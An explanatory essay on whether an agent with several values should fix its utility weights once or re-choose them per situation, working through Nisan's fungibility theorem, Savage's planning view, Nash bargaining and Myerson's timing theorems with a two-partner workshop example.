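# Fixed or Re-chosen Utility Weights: Precommitment and the Choice of a Policy as a Single Decision

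## The question: one set of weights, or a new set for each situation

People who care about more than one thing have to decide how much each counts. A parent weighs an hour with the children against an hour's pay, and a committee weighs one member's project against another's. Decision theory and social choice theory (the study of how groups decide) usually describe such trade-offs with weights. For each option, the agent multiplies the amount of each good by its weight and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the largest total.

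Theorists disagree about when the agent should set its weights. Some think it should set them once, before it knows which choices it will face, and then keep them fixed. Others think the right weights depend on what is possible on each occasion, so an agent that always uses the same weights will sometimes make a bad compromise. The disagreement is easy to overlook because almost any sensible choice, taken by itself, can be justified by some set of weights.

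### Values, menus and policies

A *value* is something an agent or group cares about, together with a number that measures it. *A fungibility theorem* (Nisan 2013), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, lists one's own welfare, one's family's welfare, the survival of human civilisation and the total welfare of all mammals among its examples. In a group, each member's interests can count as one value. The number must be defined so that, other things equal, the agent wants its expected size (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability) to be larger.

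The condition is stricter than it sounds. A commenter on the post imagined someone who survives for roughly as many days as the smaller of two stocks, food and water. Offered 1,000 units of one or 100 units of each, an agent that maximises a weighted sum of food and water takes the 1,000 and dies after a day, when the other offer would have kept it alive for more than 100. Another participant answered that food is not a value in the required sense, because someone with three units of water and no food would rather have three units of food for certain than an even chance of seven, although the gamble has the higher expected amount. In this example, days survived would meet the condition, and food and water are only means to them. The exchange ended with an admission that many things people list side by side, such as their own happiness and average happiness, probably fail it too. The question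 about weights therefore applies cleanly only to values that meet the condition, and finding such values takes some work.

A *situation* is an occasion for choice, defined by what the agent knows and by its *menu*, the set of options open to it. Each option is described by how much of every value it yields. Menus include lotteries over options, and a lottery yields the average of its prizes, which excludes cases where the lottery itself matters. Wei Dai, arguing with Nisan in the comments, raised fairness as a hard case. A person with one candy left may prefer tossing a coin between Alice and Bob to giving it to either of them. Nisan's theory sets such preferences aside by assuming a source of chance that doesn't itself affect any of the values.

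A *policy* is a plan for what to do in every situation that might arise. To compare policies, the agent needs a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to situations before learning which one it faces. With a prior, each policy has an expected yield of each value, just as an option does. Economists use *ex ante* for the time before anyone knows which situation has arisen and *ex post* for the time after.

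An option is *Pareto optimal* in its menu if no available alternative gives more of one value without giving less of another. The Pareto optimal options form the menu's *frontier*. The same test applies to policies, with expected yields in place of yields and the set of all policies in place of the menu. Whether a policy made up entirely of Pareto optimal options is itself Pareto optimal is a separate question, and much of the dispute depends on the answer.

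*Weights* are the non-negative numbers by which the agent multiplies its values before adding them. Only their ratio matters, since doubling all of them changes no choice. The ratio acts as an exchange rate between values. In Nisan's illustration, it makes an hour of one's time worth some number of dollars. A *fixed-weight rule* maximises the same weighted sum in every situation. A *bargaining rule* picks a compromise based on the shape of the menu of options, so the weights that would justify its choice can change when the menu does. *Precommitment* means settling now what will happen later, so that neither one's later self nor the other parties can reopen the decision.

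### Two menus

Suppose there are two values and two possible situations, A and B. In A the menu runs from (4, 0) to (0, 1), where the first number is the amount of value 1 and the second is the amount of value 2. In B it runs from (1, 0) to (0, 4). Lotteries over the two ends of a menu fill in the straight line between them, so an even chance of (4, 0) and (0, 1) counts as (2, 0.5).

For example, two partners might have one free day in a shared workshop. In A the materials on hand suit the first partner's trade, and in B they suit the second's. A policy consists of one point for A and one for B. If the situations are equally likely under the prior, the policy of always giving the first partner the whole day has an expected yield of 2.5 for value 1 (half of 4 plus half of 1) and 0 for value 2. Every point on either line is Pareto optimal in its menu, because moving along the line always gives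 one partner more and the other less.

The best-known bargaining rule, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the option that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without an agreement. If disagreement leaves the workshop shut, at (0, 0), then in A a lottery that gives (4, 0) with probability *t* yields 4*t* of value 1 and 1 − *t* of value 2. The product is 4*t*(1 − *t*), which is largest at *t* = 1/2. So the Nash rule gives each partner half the day in both cases, which yields (2, 0.5) in A and, with the roles exchanged, (0.5, 2) in B.

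The weights that would justify those choices can be written *w*₁ and *w*₂. In A, the two ends of the menu score 4*w*₁ and *w*₂, and the even lottery, (2, 0.5), scores their average. An average can match the larger of two numbers only if the numbers are equal, so the lottery is a maximum only when *w*₂ = 4*w*₁, which gives weights of 1:4. In B, the ends score *w*₁ and 4*w*₂, so equality requires *w*₁ = 4*w*₂, which gives weights of 4:1.

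The implied weights can also be computed directly from the gains. A small increase in a value raises the product by a larger proportion when the gain in that value is small, so at the Nash point each value's implied weight is proportional to one divided by its gain. At (2, 0.5) that gives 1/2 and 2, or 1:4 again. This is why the value that gains less in a menu gets the heavier weight there.

Can one pair of weights support both choices? It would have to satisfy *w*₂ = 4*w*₁ and *w*₁ = 4*w*₂ at once, which forces both weights to zero. With zero weights every option ties with every other and the rule recommends nothing, so at least one weight has to be positive. A fixed-weight rule on these menus behaves quite differently from the Nash rule:

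| Weight on value 2, with the weight on value 1 set at 1 | Choice in A | Choice in B |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/4 | (4, 0) | (1, 0) |
| between 1/4 and 4 | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |
| above 4 | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |

With weights of exactly 1:4, all the options in A tie, so the agent can choose the Nash point there. In B, the same agent scores (0.5, 2) at 8.5 and (0, 4) at 16, so it has to choose (0, 4). With weights of exactly 4:1, the options in B tie instead, and the agent has to choose (4, 0) in A.

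### The order of two claims

These two sentences use nearly the same words:

- For every situation there are weights that justify the choice.
- There are weights that justify the choice in every situation.

Under the Nash rule, the first sentence is true of A and B and the second is false. The sentences differ in the order of their quantifiers, "every" and "there are". *Pascal's Mugging and the Order of Quantification* illustrates the difference with two claims about liking. The claim that everybody likes somebody holds even if no two people like the same person. The claim that there is somebody whom everybody likes is stronger, because it implies the first claim but is not implied by it.

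Nisan's theorem in *A fungibility theorem* is, in brief, that every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the values. Nisan offered this as a reason to adopt such a sum and start maximising it. A commenter called kilobug objected that the theorem only finds suitable coefficients for each situation, "which is not what being an optimizer is". In Nisan's usage, an optimiser always maximises the expected value of the same function.

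In the first version of the objection, kilobug mixed up the set of policies with the values, and agreed to having got them "backwards" when another participant pointed this out. The restated objection kept the core claim that different individuals may have different weights, but one individual cannot use different weights in different situations and still claim to have a utility function. Someone who can pick new coefficients every time can justify almost anything.

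The other participant was still not satisfied, pointing out that the theorem concerns a single, fixed collection of policies and that the values are functions defined on that collection, so using another collection changes the problem. This reading is right, since the theorem never compares two collections and makes no claim about weights that hold across them, but it does not remove the worry. An agent who applies the theorem to menu A and then to menu B gets weights for each, with no guarantee that they match. If the agent instead applies it once, to the set of whole policies, it gets a single set of weights for the policy it has picked. The theorem's implications for the weights in A and B therefore depend on which collection the agent applies it to. That is a question about how to describe the decision, and more care with the quantifiers will not settle it.

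Wei Dai's version of the objection, which avoids the slip, treats a decision procedure as a function that takes a menu and returns one option. Even if the procedure always returns a Pareto optimal option, it need not be equivalent to maximising a fixed weighted sum, because different menus may require different weights to reproduce its choices. The Nash rule on A and B is an example.

The participants argued for some time before they found where they differed. Vaniver, another commenter, imagined two people pooling their money for one ticket in a lottery with exotic animals as prizes, and expected the weights they had once agreed on to carry over to new tickets. Wei Dai replied that he and Vaniver had different ideas of how people make joint decisions, and that he was thinking of bargaining rules such as Nash's.

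Vaniver then worked through the case. The first ticket is worth 0.66 to the first person and 1.24 to the second, the second ticket is worth 0.64 and 1.86, and without a deal they have 0.635 and 1. The first ticket therefore gains them 0.025 and 0.24, and the second gains them 0.005 and 0.86. If they must buy one of the two outright, the Nash rule favours the first ticket (a product of 0.006 against 0.0043), while equal weights favour the second (a total of 2.5 against 1.9). Under the Nash rule, the first person gets their way because they hardly care whether there is a deal. If a new ticket then offers a decent chance of an ibis, which the first person badly wants, they start to care about a deal and lose their strong bargaining position, even though neither person's tastes have changed.

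### The answers on offer

Nisan's answer is to fix the weights once. Nisan told kilobug that if the agent has a prior over the situations it will face, can precommit, and can ignore the difficulty of computing the best plan, "then there is only one situation". In that situation the agent chooses a policy, which its later acts carry out. In the workshop example, the partners would decide today what to do in both A and B, using one pair of weights.

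The opposite answer is to choose new weights each time, or to apply a bargaining rule to each menu of options without specifying any weights. Wei Dai claimed only that Pareto optimality by itself gives no reason to replace such a procedure with maximising a single weighted sum.

At least two other answers fall between these. An agent might fix weights only within a limited domain. Nisan came close to this when pressed about charity, suggesting that a donor might come to see the need for a utility function "for a particular domain" and then look for one by other means, since the theorem does not guarantee a satisfactory one. The partners could then have standing weights for workshop days and none for anything else they share.

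The weights may also change by a rule that everyone settles in advance. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers a machine that acts for several people who disagree about the facts. It shows that a Pareto optimal policy must shift the priority it places on each person's expected utility over time, by a factor proportional to how well that person's beliefs predict what the machine observes. Suppose two people start with equal weights, and one gave a probability of 0.8 to what the machine then observes while the other gave it 0.2. Their weights become 4:1. Weights change under the Nash rule too, but here they change according to whose predictions came true, and the shape of the menu affects them only if the two people had disagreed about which menu would turn up.

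## The case for fixing the weights once

The case for fixed weights begins with a claim about what counts as one decision. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972) introduced the claim in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, with the example of making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and an unbroken sixth egg may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. If the cook breaks it into the bowl and it spoils the omelet, the cook seems to face a new decision about what to have for breakfast instead.

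Savage answered that the list of options was too short. "Break it into the bowl" should be split into several options, each with a different plan for what to do if that goes wrong, such as having toast or taking the family to a restaurant. The cook picks one of these at the start, so what looked like a chain of decisions becomes a single one. In general, Savage proposed that the "choice of a policy or plan be regarded as a single decision".

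Savage thought that statisticians already worked this way, because they decide how to analyse an experiment when they design it. Most experimenters of his time supposed that the statistician's job was to draw conclusions from data already gathered. Savage's description doesn't assign dates to decisions, because the person decides now on a plan that can include waiting for an observation before acting. He doubted that anyone could plan a whole life like this, but he kept it as the model for problems small enough to allow it.

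The person in Savage's theory has a single ranking of acts, whose consequences can involve money, health, the approval of friends or the well-being of others, and Savage wasn't writing about weights here. But an agent that has several values and chooses a whole plan has to weigh those values against each other only once, when it picks the plan. Stuart Armstrong and Nisan each turned this into an argument for fixed weights in a LessWrong post.

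### Agreeing before anyone knows the game

Armstrong's post, *If you don't know the name of the game, just tell me*, starts with two players dividing some money. They can take €1 and €3, €2 each, or €3 and €1, and they get nothing if they fail to agree. They can also agree to give the first player an aircraft carrier and the second player nothing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a rival to the Nash rule, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Here the result is roughly a coin toss between the carrier for the first player and €3 for the second.

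Suppose the players have to choose their rule before they know which of them will have the carrier option, and each is equally likely to have it. If they stick with Kalai–Smorodinsky, each has a one-in-four chance of a carrier and gets about a euro on average. If they agree instead that whoever has the option takes the carrier, each has a one-in-two chance of getting one. Both players do better under the second rule because each gives up about a euro on average for an extra one-in-four chance of a carrier.

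The workshop partners are in the same position. Their menu ranges from (4, 0) to (0, 1) in A and from (1, 0) to (0, 4) in B. The table gives the expected yields of five policies when A and B are equally likely.

| Policy | In A | In B | Expected yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash rule in each situation | (2, 0.5) | (0.5, 2) | (1.25, 1.25) |
| Day goes to the partner whom the materials suit | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, 2) |
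| Day always goes to the first partner | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | (2.5, 0) |
| Day always goes to the second partner | (0, 1) | (0, 4) | (0, 2.5) |
| Day goes to the partner whom the materials don't suit | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Each partner gets 1.25 if they bargain in each situation, and 2 if the day goes to the partner who can use it. They could also get 1.25 each without bargaining, by tossing one coin now and letting the winner have the workshop whatever happens.

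The loss comes from two transfers, each of which takes more from one partner than it gives the other. In A the Nash rule takes 2 units from the first partner to give the second half a unit, and in B it does the reverse. If both partners forgo these transfers, each gains 2 units in one situation and loses 0.5 in the other. Each situation has a probability of one half, so each partner's expected gain is (2 − 0.5)/2 = 0.75 units.

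The same trade is open to agents in many other cases. At the Nash point in A, an agent must give up a quarter of a unit of value 2 to gain one more unit of value 1. In B it must give up 4 units. The agent can therefore take a little more of value 1 in A and a little less in B. If it sizes the two changes so that the expected amount of value 1 stays the same, the expected amount of value 2 rises by 3.75 units, the difference between the two rates, for every expected unit of value 1 moved. Such a trade exists whenever the rates differ between two situations and the agent's choices leave room to move in the right directions. A policy that leaves no such trade open must weigh the values at rates that fit every situation at once.

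Some readers of the post found this puzzling, since the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules pick Pareto optimal outcomes by definition. One of them, Perplexed, explained in the comments that whether a bargain is Pareto optimal depends on what the bargainers know, so the test changes when the coin lands. Economists had drawn this distinction long before. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) compared six concepts of efficiency that differ partly in when people's welfare is evaluated. In the workshop, the Nash rule is Pareto optimal ex post, in both A and B, but not ex ante.

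### The theorem

*A fungibility theorem* states the general result for any number of values. Let *V*ᵢ(*p*) be the expected yield of value *i* under policy *p*, for *i* from 1 to *n*. The theorem needs a convexity condition, meaning that for every weighted average of two policies' yields, some policy achieves that average. Formally, for any two policies *p* and *q* and any probability *t*, there is a policy *r* such that *V*ᵢ(*r*) = *tV*ᵢ(*p*) + (1 − *t*)*V*ᵢ(*q*) for every value *i*.

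**Theorem.** If the condition holds and *p*\* is a Pareto optimal policy, then there are non-negative weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, not all zero, such that no policy has a larger total *w*₁*V*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*V*ₙ than *p*\*.

Nisan's own wording leaves out "not all zero", but the proof always delivers at least one positive weight.

The condition holds because the agent can randomise. Given policies *p* and *q*, the agent can draw a random number today and follow *p* with probability *t* and *q* otherwise. This procedure is itself a policy, and its expected yields are the required averages. The partners could also wait to randomise until they know whether they are in A or B. Only one of the two will arise, so mixing the choices that *p* and *q* prescribe there in the same proportions gives the same expected yields.

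The theorem can fail without convexity. Suppose an agent has just three policies, yielding (4, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 4), and can't randomise. The middle policy is Pareto optimal, but no weights make it a maximum, because its weighted total is 1.5(*w*₁ + *w*₂) and the better of the other two has a total of at least 2(*w*₁ + *w*₂). If the agent can randomise, an even chance of (4, 0) and (0, 4) yields (2, 2) in expectation, so the middle policy is no longer Pareto optimal and no longer a counterexample.

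The set of achievable points can be convex even without lotteries. *Pareto Optimality and Planner's Problem* (2018), a set of lecture notes from an economics course, gets convexity for a whole economy by assuming that people's utility functions are concave (so extra goods add no more utility than earlier ones did) and that production possibilities are convex. *Supportedness in Multiobjective optimization* (2025) recounts a weaker condition that is also enough, which is that the set becomes convex once every point worse than an achievable one is added to it. The points that maximise some weighted sum are then exactly those that no alternative beats on every value at once.

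The proof uses a standard fact of geometry, the separating hyperplane theorem. A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the corresponding flat surface in higher dimensions. The theorem applies to two convex sets, meaning sets that contain the whole line segment between any two of their points. If one set has an interior and the other doesn't reach into it, some hyperplane runs between them.

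1. Plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected yields, and call the set of these points *X*. By the convexity condition, *X* is convex. Let *x*\* be the point for *p*\*.

2. Let *D* be the set of all points that are larger than *x*\* in every coordinate. With two values, this is the region above and to the right of *x*\*, without its edges. *D* is convex too. It has no point in common with *X*, because a policy in *D* would yield more of every value than *p*\*, and *p*\* is Pareto optimal.

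3. The separating hyperplane theorem now supplies numbers *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, not all zero, with the following property. Write *w*·*x* for the weighted total *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ. Then *w*·*x* ≤ *w*·*d* for every point *x* in *X* and every point *d* in *D*.

4. None of these numbers is negative. Suppose *w*₁ were. *D* contains points whose first coordinate is as large as one likes, with the other coordinates just above those of *x*\*. Moving out along these points would push *w*·*d* below any given number, including *w*·*x*\*. But *x*\* is in *X*, so step 3 rules that out. The same argument works for every other coordinate.

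5. *D* also contains points as close to *x*\* as one likes, so *w*·*d* can come as close to *w*·*x*\* as one likes. For any *x* in *X*, *w*·*x* is no larger than any of these totals, so it can't be larger than *w*·*x*\*. Hence *p*\* has the largest weighted total of all policies, which is what the theorem claims.

We can check this in the workshop example, where the expected yields of all the policies fill a parallelogram with corners at (2.5, 0), (2, 2), (0, 2.5) and (0.5, 0.5). The line on which the two coordinates sum to 4 touches the parallelogram only at (2, 2), so equal weights support that point. The bargaining policy is at the centre, (1.25, 1.25). Every line through the centre has part of the parallelogram on each side, so no weights support the bargaining policy.

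Nisan's longer proof, in *Appendix to: A fungibility theorem* (2013), finds the hyperplane as the limit of a sequence of other hyperplanes. The theorem requires a finite list of values and doesn't guarantee that a Pareto optimal policy exists. In Savage's example, someone may choose any annual income below $100,000, so no choice is optimal because a slightly larger income is always available. A Pareto optimal policy does exist if the set *X* is closed and bounded, and the workshop meets that condition.

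### From the policy back to each situation

So far the weights apply only to whole policies, but a partner who arrives at the workshop and finds materials for situation A needs to know what to do in A. Turning the theorem into a rule for single situations takes one more step, and the claim that the same weights should govern every choice depends on that step.

Let *a* be the option that a policy picks in A and *b* the option that it picks in B. The policy's weighted total is

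½(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂) + ½(*w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂).

The first bracket depends only on the choice in A and the second only on the choice in B, so the partners can maximise the sum by maximising each bracket separately. In both A and B, that means maximising the same expression, *w*₁ times value 1 plus *w*₂ times value 2.

The same argument works with more situations, which add more brackets, each multiplied by the probability of its situation. Conversely, a policy that maximises the weighted total must pick an option with the largest weighted sum in every situation that has a positive probability. Otherwise, swapping in a better option in one of those situations, and changing nothing else, would raise the total. Armstrong used this swap to show that every Pareto optimal way of settling an uncertain game maximises the same weighted sum in each of the games that might turn up.

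Armstrong also proved the converse, that an agent's policy is Pareto optimal if the weights are positive and the agent maximises the weighted sum in every situation. A policy that gave more of one value and no less of the others would have a larger weighted total, but by the argument above no policy has a larger total.

The probabilities don't affect the day's decision, because each one multiplies a whole bracket and so doesn't change which option makes that bracket largest. The partners need a prior to work out what each policy yields and to decide which weights they want, but after that a partner in the workshop can choose using only the weights and the menu.

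All this assumes that what the agent gets in one situation doesn't depend on its plan for another. Armstrong extended the result to several games in a row under the same assumption, and used shoes to show how it can fail. If one game is for a left shoe and the next is for the right one, an agent that wins the left shoe values the right one far more than before. The second bracket then depends on the first choice, so the agent can't maximise the two separately. Nor can it do so if other people can see the plan and respond to it.

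Nisan replied to kilobug that with a prior and precommitment "there is only one situation". The reduction completes this reply because it applies the weights behind the chosen policy in every situation. Nisan conceded Wei Dai's point about procedures that pick a Pareto optimal option from each menu, but answered that a procedure that is Pareto optimal when judged together with a prior is equivalent to using fixed weights.

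Nisan thought this a better reason for using a utility function than the best-known alternative, the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences obey four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some function, but it is less useful to someone who breaks the axioms. In Nisan's example, a child would rather be an astronaut than a mermaid, a dinosaur than an astronaut, and a mermaid than a dinosaur. To follow any utility function, the child would have to go against at least one of these preferences, and the theorem gives no reason to do so.

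The fungibility theorem assumes only that the agent wants more of each of its values, other things equal. If a Pareto optimal policy improves on the agent's present one, then some set of fixed weights supports a policy that gives the agent more of at least one value and no less of any other. John Harsanyi's theorem on social welfare reaches a similar conclusion, but it assumes that society has its own utility function to maximise.

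The theorem shows that a Pareto optimal policy makes choices that maximize a weighted sum of utilities for some fixed weights, up to ties. It doesn't show that the agent has to compute that sum to make them. The partners, for example, could follow the policy that yields (2, 2) by hanging a schedule on the workshop door. After a long exchange, Nisan and Wei Dai agreed that part of their dispute had come from confusing these two claims.

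### Ranges of weights, and ties

In the workshop, you can infer little about the weights from a good policy. Set the weight on value 1 at 1 and call the weight on value 2 *r*. The policy that yields (2, 2) scores 2 + 2*r*. Always favouring the first partner scores 2.5, which is no better as long as *r* is at least 1/4. Always favouring the second scores 2.5*r*, which is no better as long as *r* is at most 4. The remaining corner, (0.5, 0.5), is worse whatever the weights. The policy that yields (2, 2) is therefore at least as good as any other for every *r* between 1/4 and 4, so partners who disagreed about whether one of them should count three times as much as the other would still run the workshop the same way.

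The weights can therefore sometimes vary from one situation to the next without losing utility. Two partners who used a ratio of 1/2 in A and 3 in B would choose (4, 0) and (0, 4), just as they would with a ratio of 1 in both. Pareto optimality requires only that some single set of weights support all the choices, whether or not the agent had that set in mind. So Armstrong's claim was too strong when he told a commenter, who thought people might bargain over part of the ratio afresh for each deal, that every change in it loses utility.

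Armstrong's warning does hold where frontiers are smooth curves. Only one line touches a smooth curve at a given point without crossing it, so only one ratio supports the choice of that point. If the ratios in two situations differ at all, the agent can make the kind of trade described above and get more of one value without losing any of the other. In the workshop, the ratios can differ somewhat without making such a trade possible, because the frontier has a corner at (2, 2) and many lines can touch a corner without crossing the frontier.

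Flat stretches of the frontier raise the opposite problem. The workshop's frontier is a straight line between the corners (2, 2) and (0, 2.5), and weights of 1:4 give every point on that line the same score of 10. Suppose the partners want the midpoint, (1, 2.25), perhaps because the second partner paid for most of the tools. These weights alone don't determine that choice, because they require (0, 4) in B but leave all the options tied in A. To reach the midpoint, the plan must also specify that the partners take the even lottery, (2, 0.5), in A.

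The weights alone are therefore an incomplete plan when there are ties. If both weights are positive, all the tied options are Pareto optimal, but the choice among them can make a large difference to what each partner gets. Armstrong assumed that every set of weights comes with a tie-breaking method. He gave the example of two people who divide €10 and whose utility rises in step with their money, so that equal weights leave every division tied. He regarded such cases as rare.

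Ties are rare because a tie in A needs a ratio of exactly 4. Someone who maximises a weighted sum over straight frontiers will therefore nearly always end up at a corner, with no sharing inside a situation. Nisan accepted a version of this about charity, and argued that a small donor has good reason, with some caveats, to give everything to the single best cause.

Zero weights produce a worse kind of tie. If we add a situation C, in which the first partner always gets 1 and the second gets anything from 0 to 3, then with no weight on value 2, all the options in C score the same. The rule therefore permits (1, 0) even though (1, 3) is available and is no worse for the first partner. Strictly positive weights prevent this, but they also miss some Pareto optimal points. If a frontier curves smoothly into a vertical edge, the point at the top of the edge is Pareto optimal, but only a weight of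 zero on the second value supports it, and that weight leaves it tied with all the worse points below.

Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) found in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* that a point in a closed convex set is Pareto optimal if and only if it survives some series of rounds, each of which keeps only the remaining points that maximise a non-negatively weighted sum. The last round must use strictly positive weights, and the series never needs more rounds than there are values. In situation C, a first round with weights of (1, 0) keeps everything, and a second with weights of (1, 1) keeps only (1, 3).

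Each round uses an ordinary weighted sum, so the reduction to single situations works in every round. In these cases, the fixed-weight view therefore requires a fixed list of weights, applied in order. The list is unnecessary when there are finitely many situations and each menu consists of finitely many options and the lotteries over them. Che and colleagues show that every Pareto optimal point then maximizes some weighted sum with strictly positive weights.

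### The choice that the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out applying the Nash rule separately in A and B, but it doesn't select (2, 2) instead. Always giving the day to the first partner is also Pareto optimal, and a ratio of, say, 1/10 supports it. So is always giving it to the second, with a ratio of 10. Pareto optimality doesn't determine which of these policies is fair or which the partners should accept.

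Armstrong argued that the players should fix a ratio in advance, and at the end of his post he said they would have to bargain over which one. Each player wants the other's utility to count for less. They could use a fixed-weight rule to choose the ratio, but that rule needs a ratio of its own, which they would also have to bargain over. Since the players have to choose the ratio only once, he saw no objection to using the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

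This works well in the workshop. If the partners apply the Nash rule once, to the parallelogram of policies, they choose the point with the largest product of expected gains. That point is (2, 2), where the product is 4 and the implied weights are equal. A bargaining rule is therefore compatible with fixed weights when the bargaining covers the whole policy. The theorem does exclude striking a new bargain in each situation when that leaves the partners at (1.25, 1.25).

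The weights also depend on the units each side uses to measure its gains. If the first partner starts counting in half-days, all the amounts of value 1 double, and the weight on value 1 must be halved to keep the policy the same. Armstrong said it would be foolish to agree on a ratio first and then let the players rescale their utilities. Perplexed compared adding two people's utilities to adding apples to oranges, which makes sense only after someone has set an exchange rate.

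One way to set the rate is to look at how much each side stands to gain. *Gains from trade*, a later post on the same problem, describes a project that tried to find the right weights and made little progress. Maximising a weighted sum still seemed correct, but every method of choosing the weights had problems. The method with the most good properties scales each party's utility so that the worst attainable outcome counts as 0 and the best as 1, and the post calls it "a very silly one". In the workshop it gives the sensible answer of equal weights, because each partner's expected yield can range from 0 to 2.5. The post also raises the concern that a much stronger party has little reason to accept weights that come from comparing the parties' utilities in the abstract.

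## Deciding before or after the uncertainty is resolved: Myerson's theorem

The fungibility theorem covers one set of policies at a time, while Wei Dai's objection was about procedures that pick an option from any menu. In economics, Myerson (1981) had already proved a theorem about such procedures in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, which asks how a group's choice depends on whether it decides before or after an uncertainty is resolved.

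The procedures in the theorem are *social choice functions*. A utility allocation is a list of numbers, one for each person. A social choice function *F* takes a set *S* of allocations and returns one of them, *F*(*S*). The sets are convex, as happens when the group can use lotteries, and comprehensive, meaning that if an allocation is in the set, so is any allocation that gives nobody more. In the workshop, comprehensiveness amounts to letting the partners waste part of the day. The Nash rule is a social choice function, and so is a fixed-weight rule with a method for breaking ties.

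### Linearity and the first theorem

Suppose menu *S* will arise with probability *t* and menu *T* otherwise. If the group waits, it gets *F*(*S*) or *F*(*T*), with expected value *tF*(*S*) + (1 − *t*)*F*(*T*). If it decides early, it has to plan for both menus by picking a point *x* from *S* and a point *y* from *T*, with expected value *tx* + (1 − *t*)*y*. The expected values of all such plans form a combined menu, *tS* + (1 − *t*)*T*. For the workshop, with A and B equally likely, this combined menu is the parallelogram of policies from the previous section with the wasteful allocations added.

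A social choice function is *linear* if the two procedures always have the same expected result:

*F*(*tS* + (1 − *t*)*T*) = *tF*(*S*) + (1 − *t*)*F*(*T*).

The Nash rule isn't linear. It gives the partners (2, 2) if they apply it before they know the materials, and (1.25, 1.25) if they apply it afterward.

**Theorem 1.** If *F* is linear and always picks a Pareto optimal allocation, then there are non-negative weights, not all zero, such that in every menu *F* picks an allocation with the largest weighted total.

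In this theorem, a single set of weights applies to every menu, which is the stronger of the two claims that kilobug and Wei Dai were arguing about. The theorem assumes only weak Pareto optimality, which rules out a choice when some alternative is better for everyone. A short proof applies the earlier hyperplane argument to a different set.

1. For any menu *S* and any *x* in it, call *x* − *F*(*S*) a refused switch. It lists what each person would gain or lose if the group moved from its choice to *x*. Collect the refused switches from all menus into one set, *U*.

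2. *U* is convex. Averaging the switches *x* − *F*(*S*) and *y* − *F*(*T*) gives *tx* + (1 − *t*)*y* minus *tF*(*S*) + (1 − *t*)*F*(*T*). The first part is a point in the combined menu and, by linearity, the second is the group's choice there. The average is therefore a refused switch too.

3. No refused switch benefits everyone, because *F* is Pareto optimal.

4. A hyperplane therefore separates *U* from the switches that would benefit everyone. It supplies non-negative weights under which no refused switch has a positive total, so in every menu nothing scores higher than the group's choice.

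In the workshop, the Nash rule rejects the switches (+2, −0.5) in A and (−0.5, +2) in B. The two switches average (+0.75, +0.75), which benefits both partners, so no single set of weights can justify rejecting both.

Linearity is a strong demand, and someone who likes bargaining rules could reject it. But the proof uses it only in step 2, where a weaker condition is enough, namely that no average of refused switches benefits everyone. This means that the choices made menu by menu are weakly Pareto optimal ex ante, whichever menus might arise and however likely each is. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) proves a similar result for a group that doesn't yet know how much each member will want each alternative. In that setting, a social choice function is efficient ex ante if and only if it maximises a sum of utilities with fixed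 weights. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) also derives weighted utilitarianism from a Pareto condition on a planner's choices.

Fixed weights can also cause a problem in groups whose members know their own utilities better than others do. In the 2023 paper's model, a fixed-weight rule gives some member a reason to misreport unless one member's utility decides everything. The partners could have this problem if each had to tell the other how useful the materials were. An agent weighing its own values doesn't have the problem in this form.

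### Concavity and the egalitarian rule

A group might accept that timing matters as long as nobody expects to lose by deciding early. Myerson's second condition, *concavity*, requires this for every person:

*F*(*tS* + (1 − *t*)*T*) ≥ *tF*(*S*) + (1 − *t*)*F*(*T*).

Every linear rule is concave, since equality satisfies the inequality. The second theorem also uses independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition from Nash's work. Under this condition, if some options are removed from a menu but the group's choice remains, the group must still choose it.

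**Theorem 2.** If *F* is concave, Pareto optimal and independent of irrelevant alternatives, then it is either utilitarian or egalitarian.

"Utilitarian" again means maximising a weighted sum with fixed weights. The egalitarian rule, in its simplest form, gives everyone the largest possible equal gain. In A the frontier meets the line of equal gains at (0.8, 0.8), because 0.8/4 + 0.8 = 1, and in B it meets the line at the same point. If the partners apply the rule to whole policies instead, they each get 2.

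To see why the egalitarian rule is concave, suppose the largest equal gain is *e* in one menu and *f* in another. A group that decides early can always plan to take those two points, which gives everyone *te* + (1 − *t*)*f*. The largest equal gain in the combined menu is therefore at least that much, and it can be larger because gains that are unequal in each situation may even out on average, as they do in the workshop.

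The Nash rule also does better when applied before the partners know whether they are in A or B, so that example doesn't show that it fails concavity. To show that, we need another situation, D, in which a customer's order settles how the workshop is used and the partners get (4, 2). Their only decision in D is whether to waste something. The table compares four rules, first when A and B are equally likely and then when A and D are.

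| Rule | A or B, deciding late | A or B, deciding early | A or D, deciding late | A or D, deciding early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Egalitarian | (0.8, 0.8) | (2, 2) | (1.4, 1.4) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Nash | (1.25, 1.25) | (2, 2) | (3, 1.25) | (4, 1) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (1.25, 1.25) | (2, 2) | (3, 1.25) | (3.2, 1.2) |

With A and D, partners who use the Nash rule late split the day evenly in A and expect (3, 1.25). If they bargain early, they give the first partner the whole day in A and expect (4, 1), because this maximizes the product of their expected gains, which is 4 compared with 3.75 for the even split. Bargaining early therefore gains the first partner 1 and loses the second 0.25. Both results are Pareto optimal ex ante, but the partners have reason to disagree about when to bargain.

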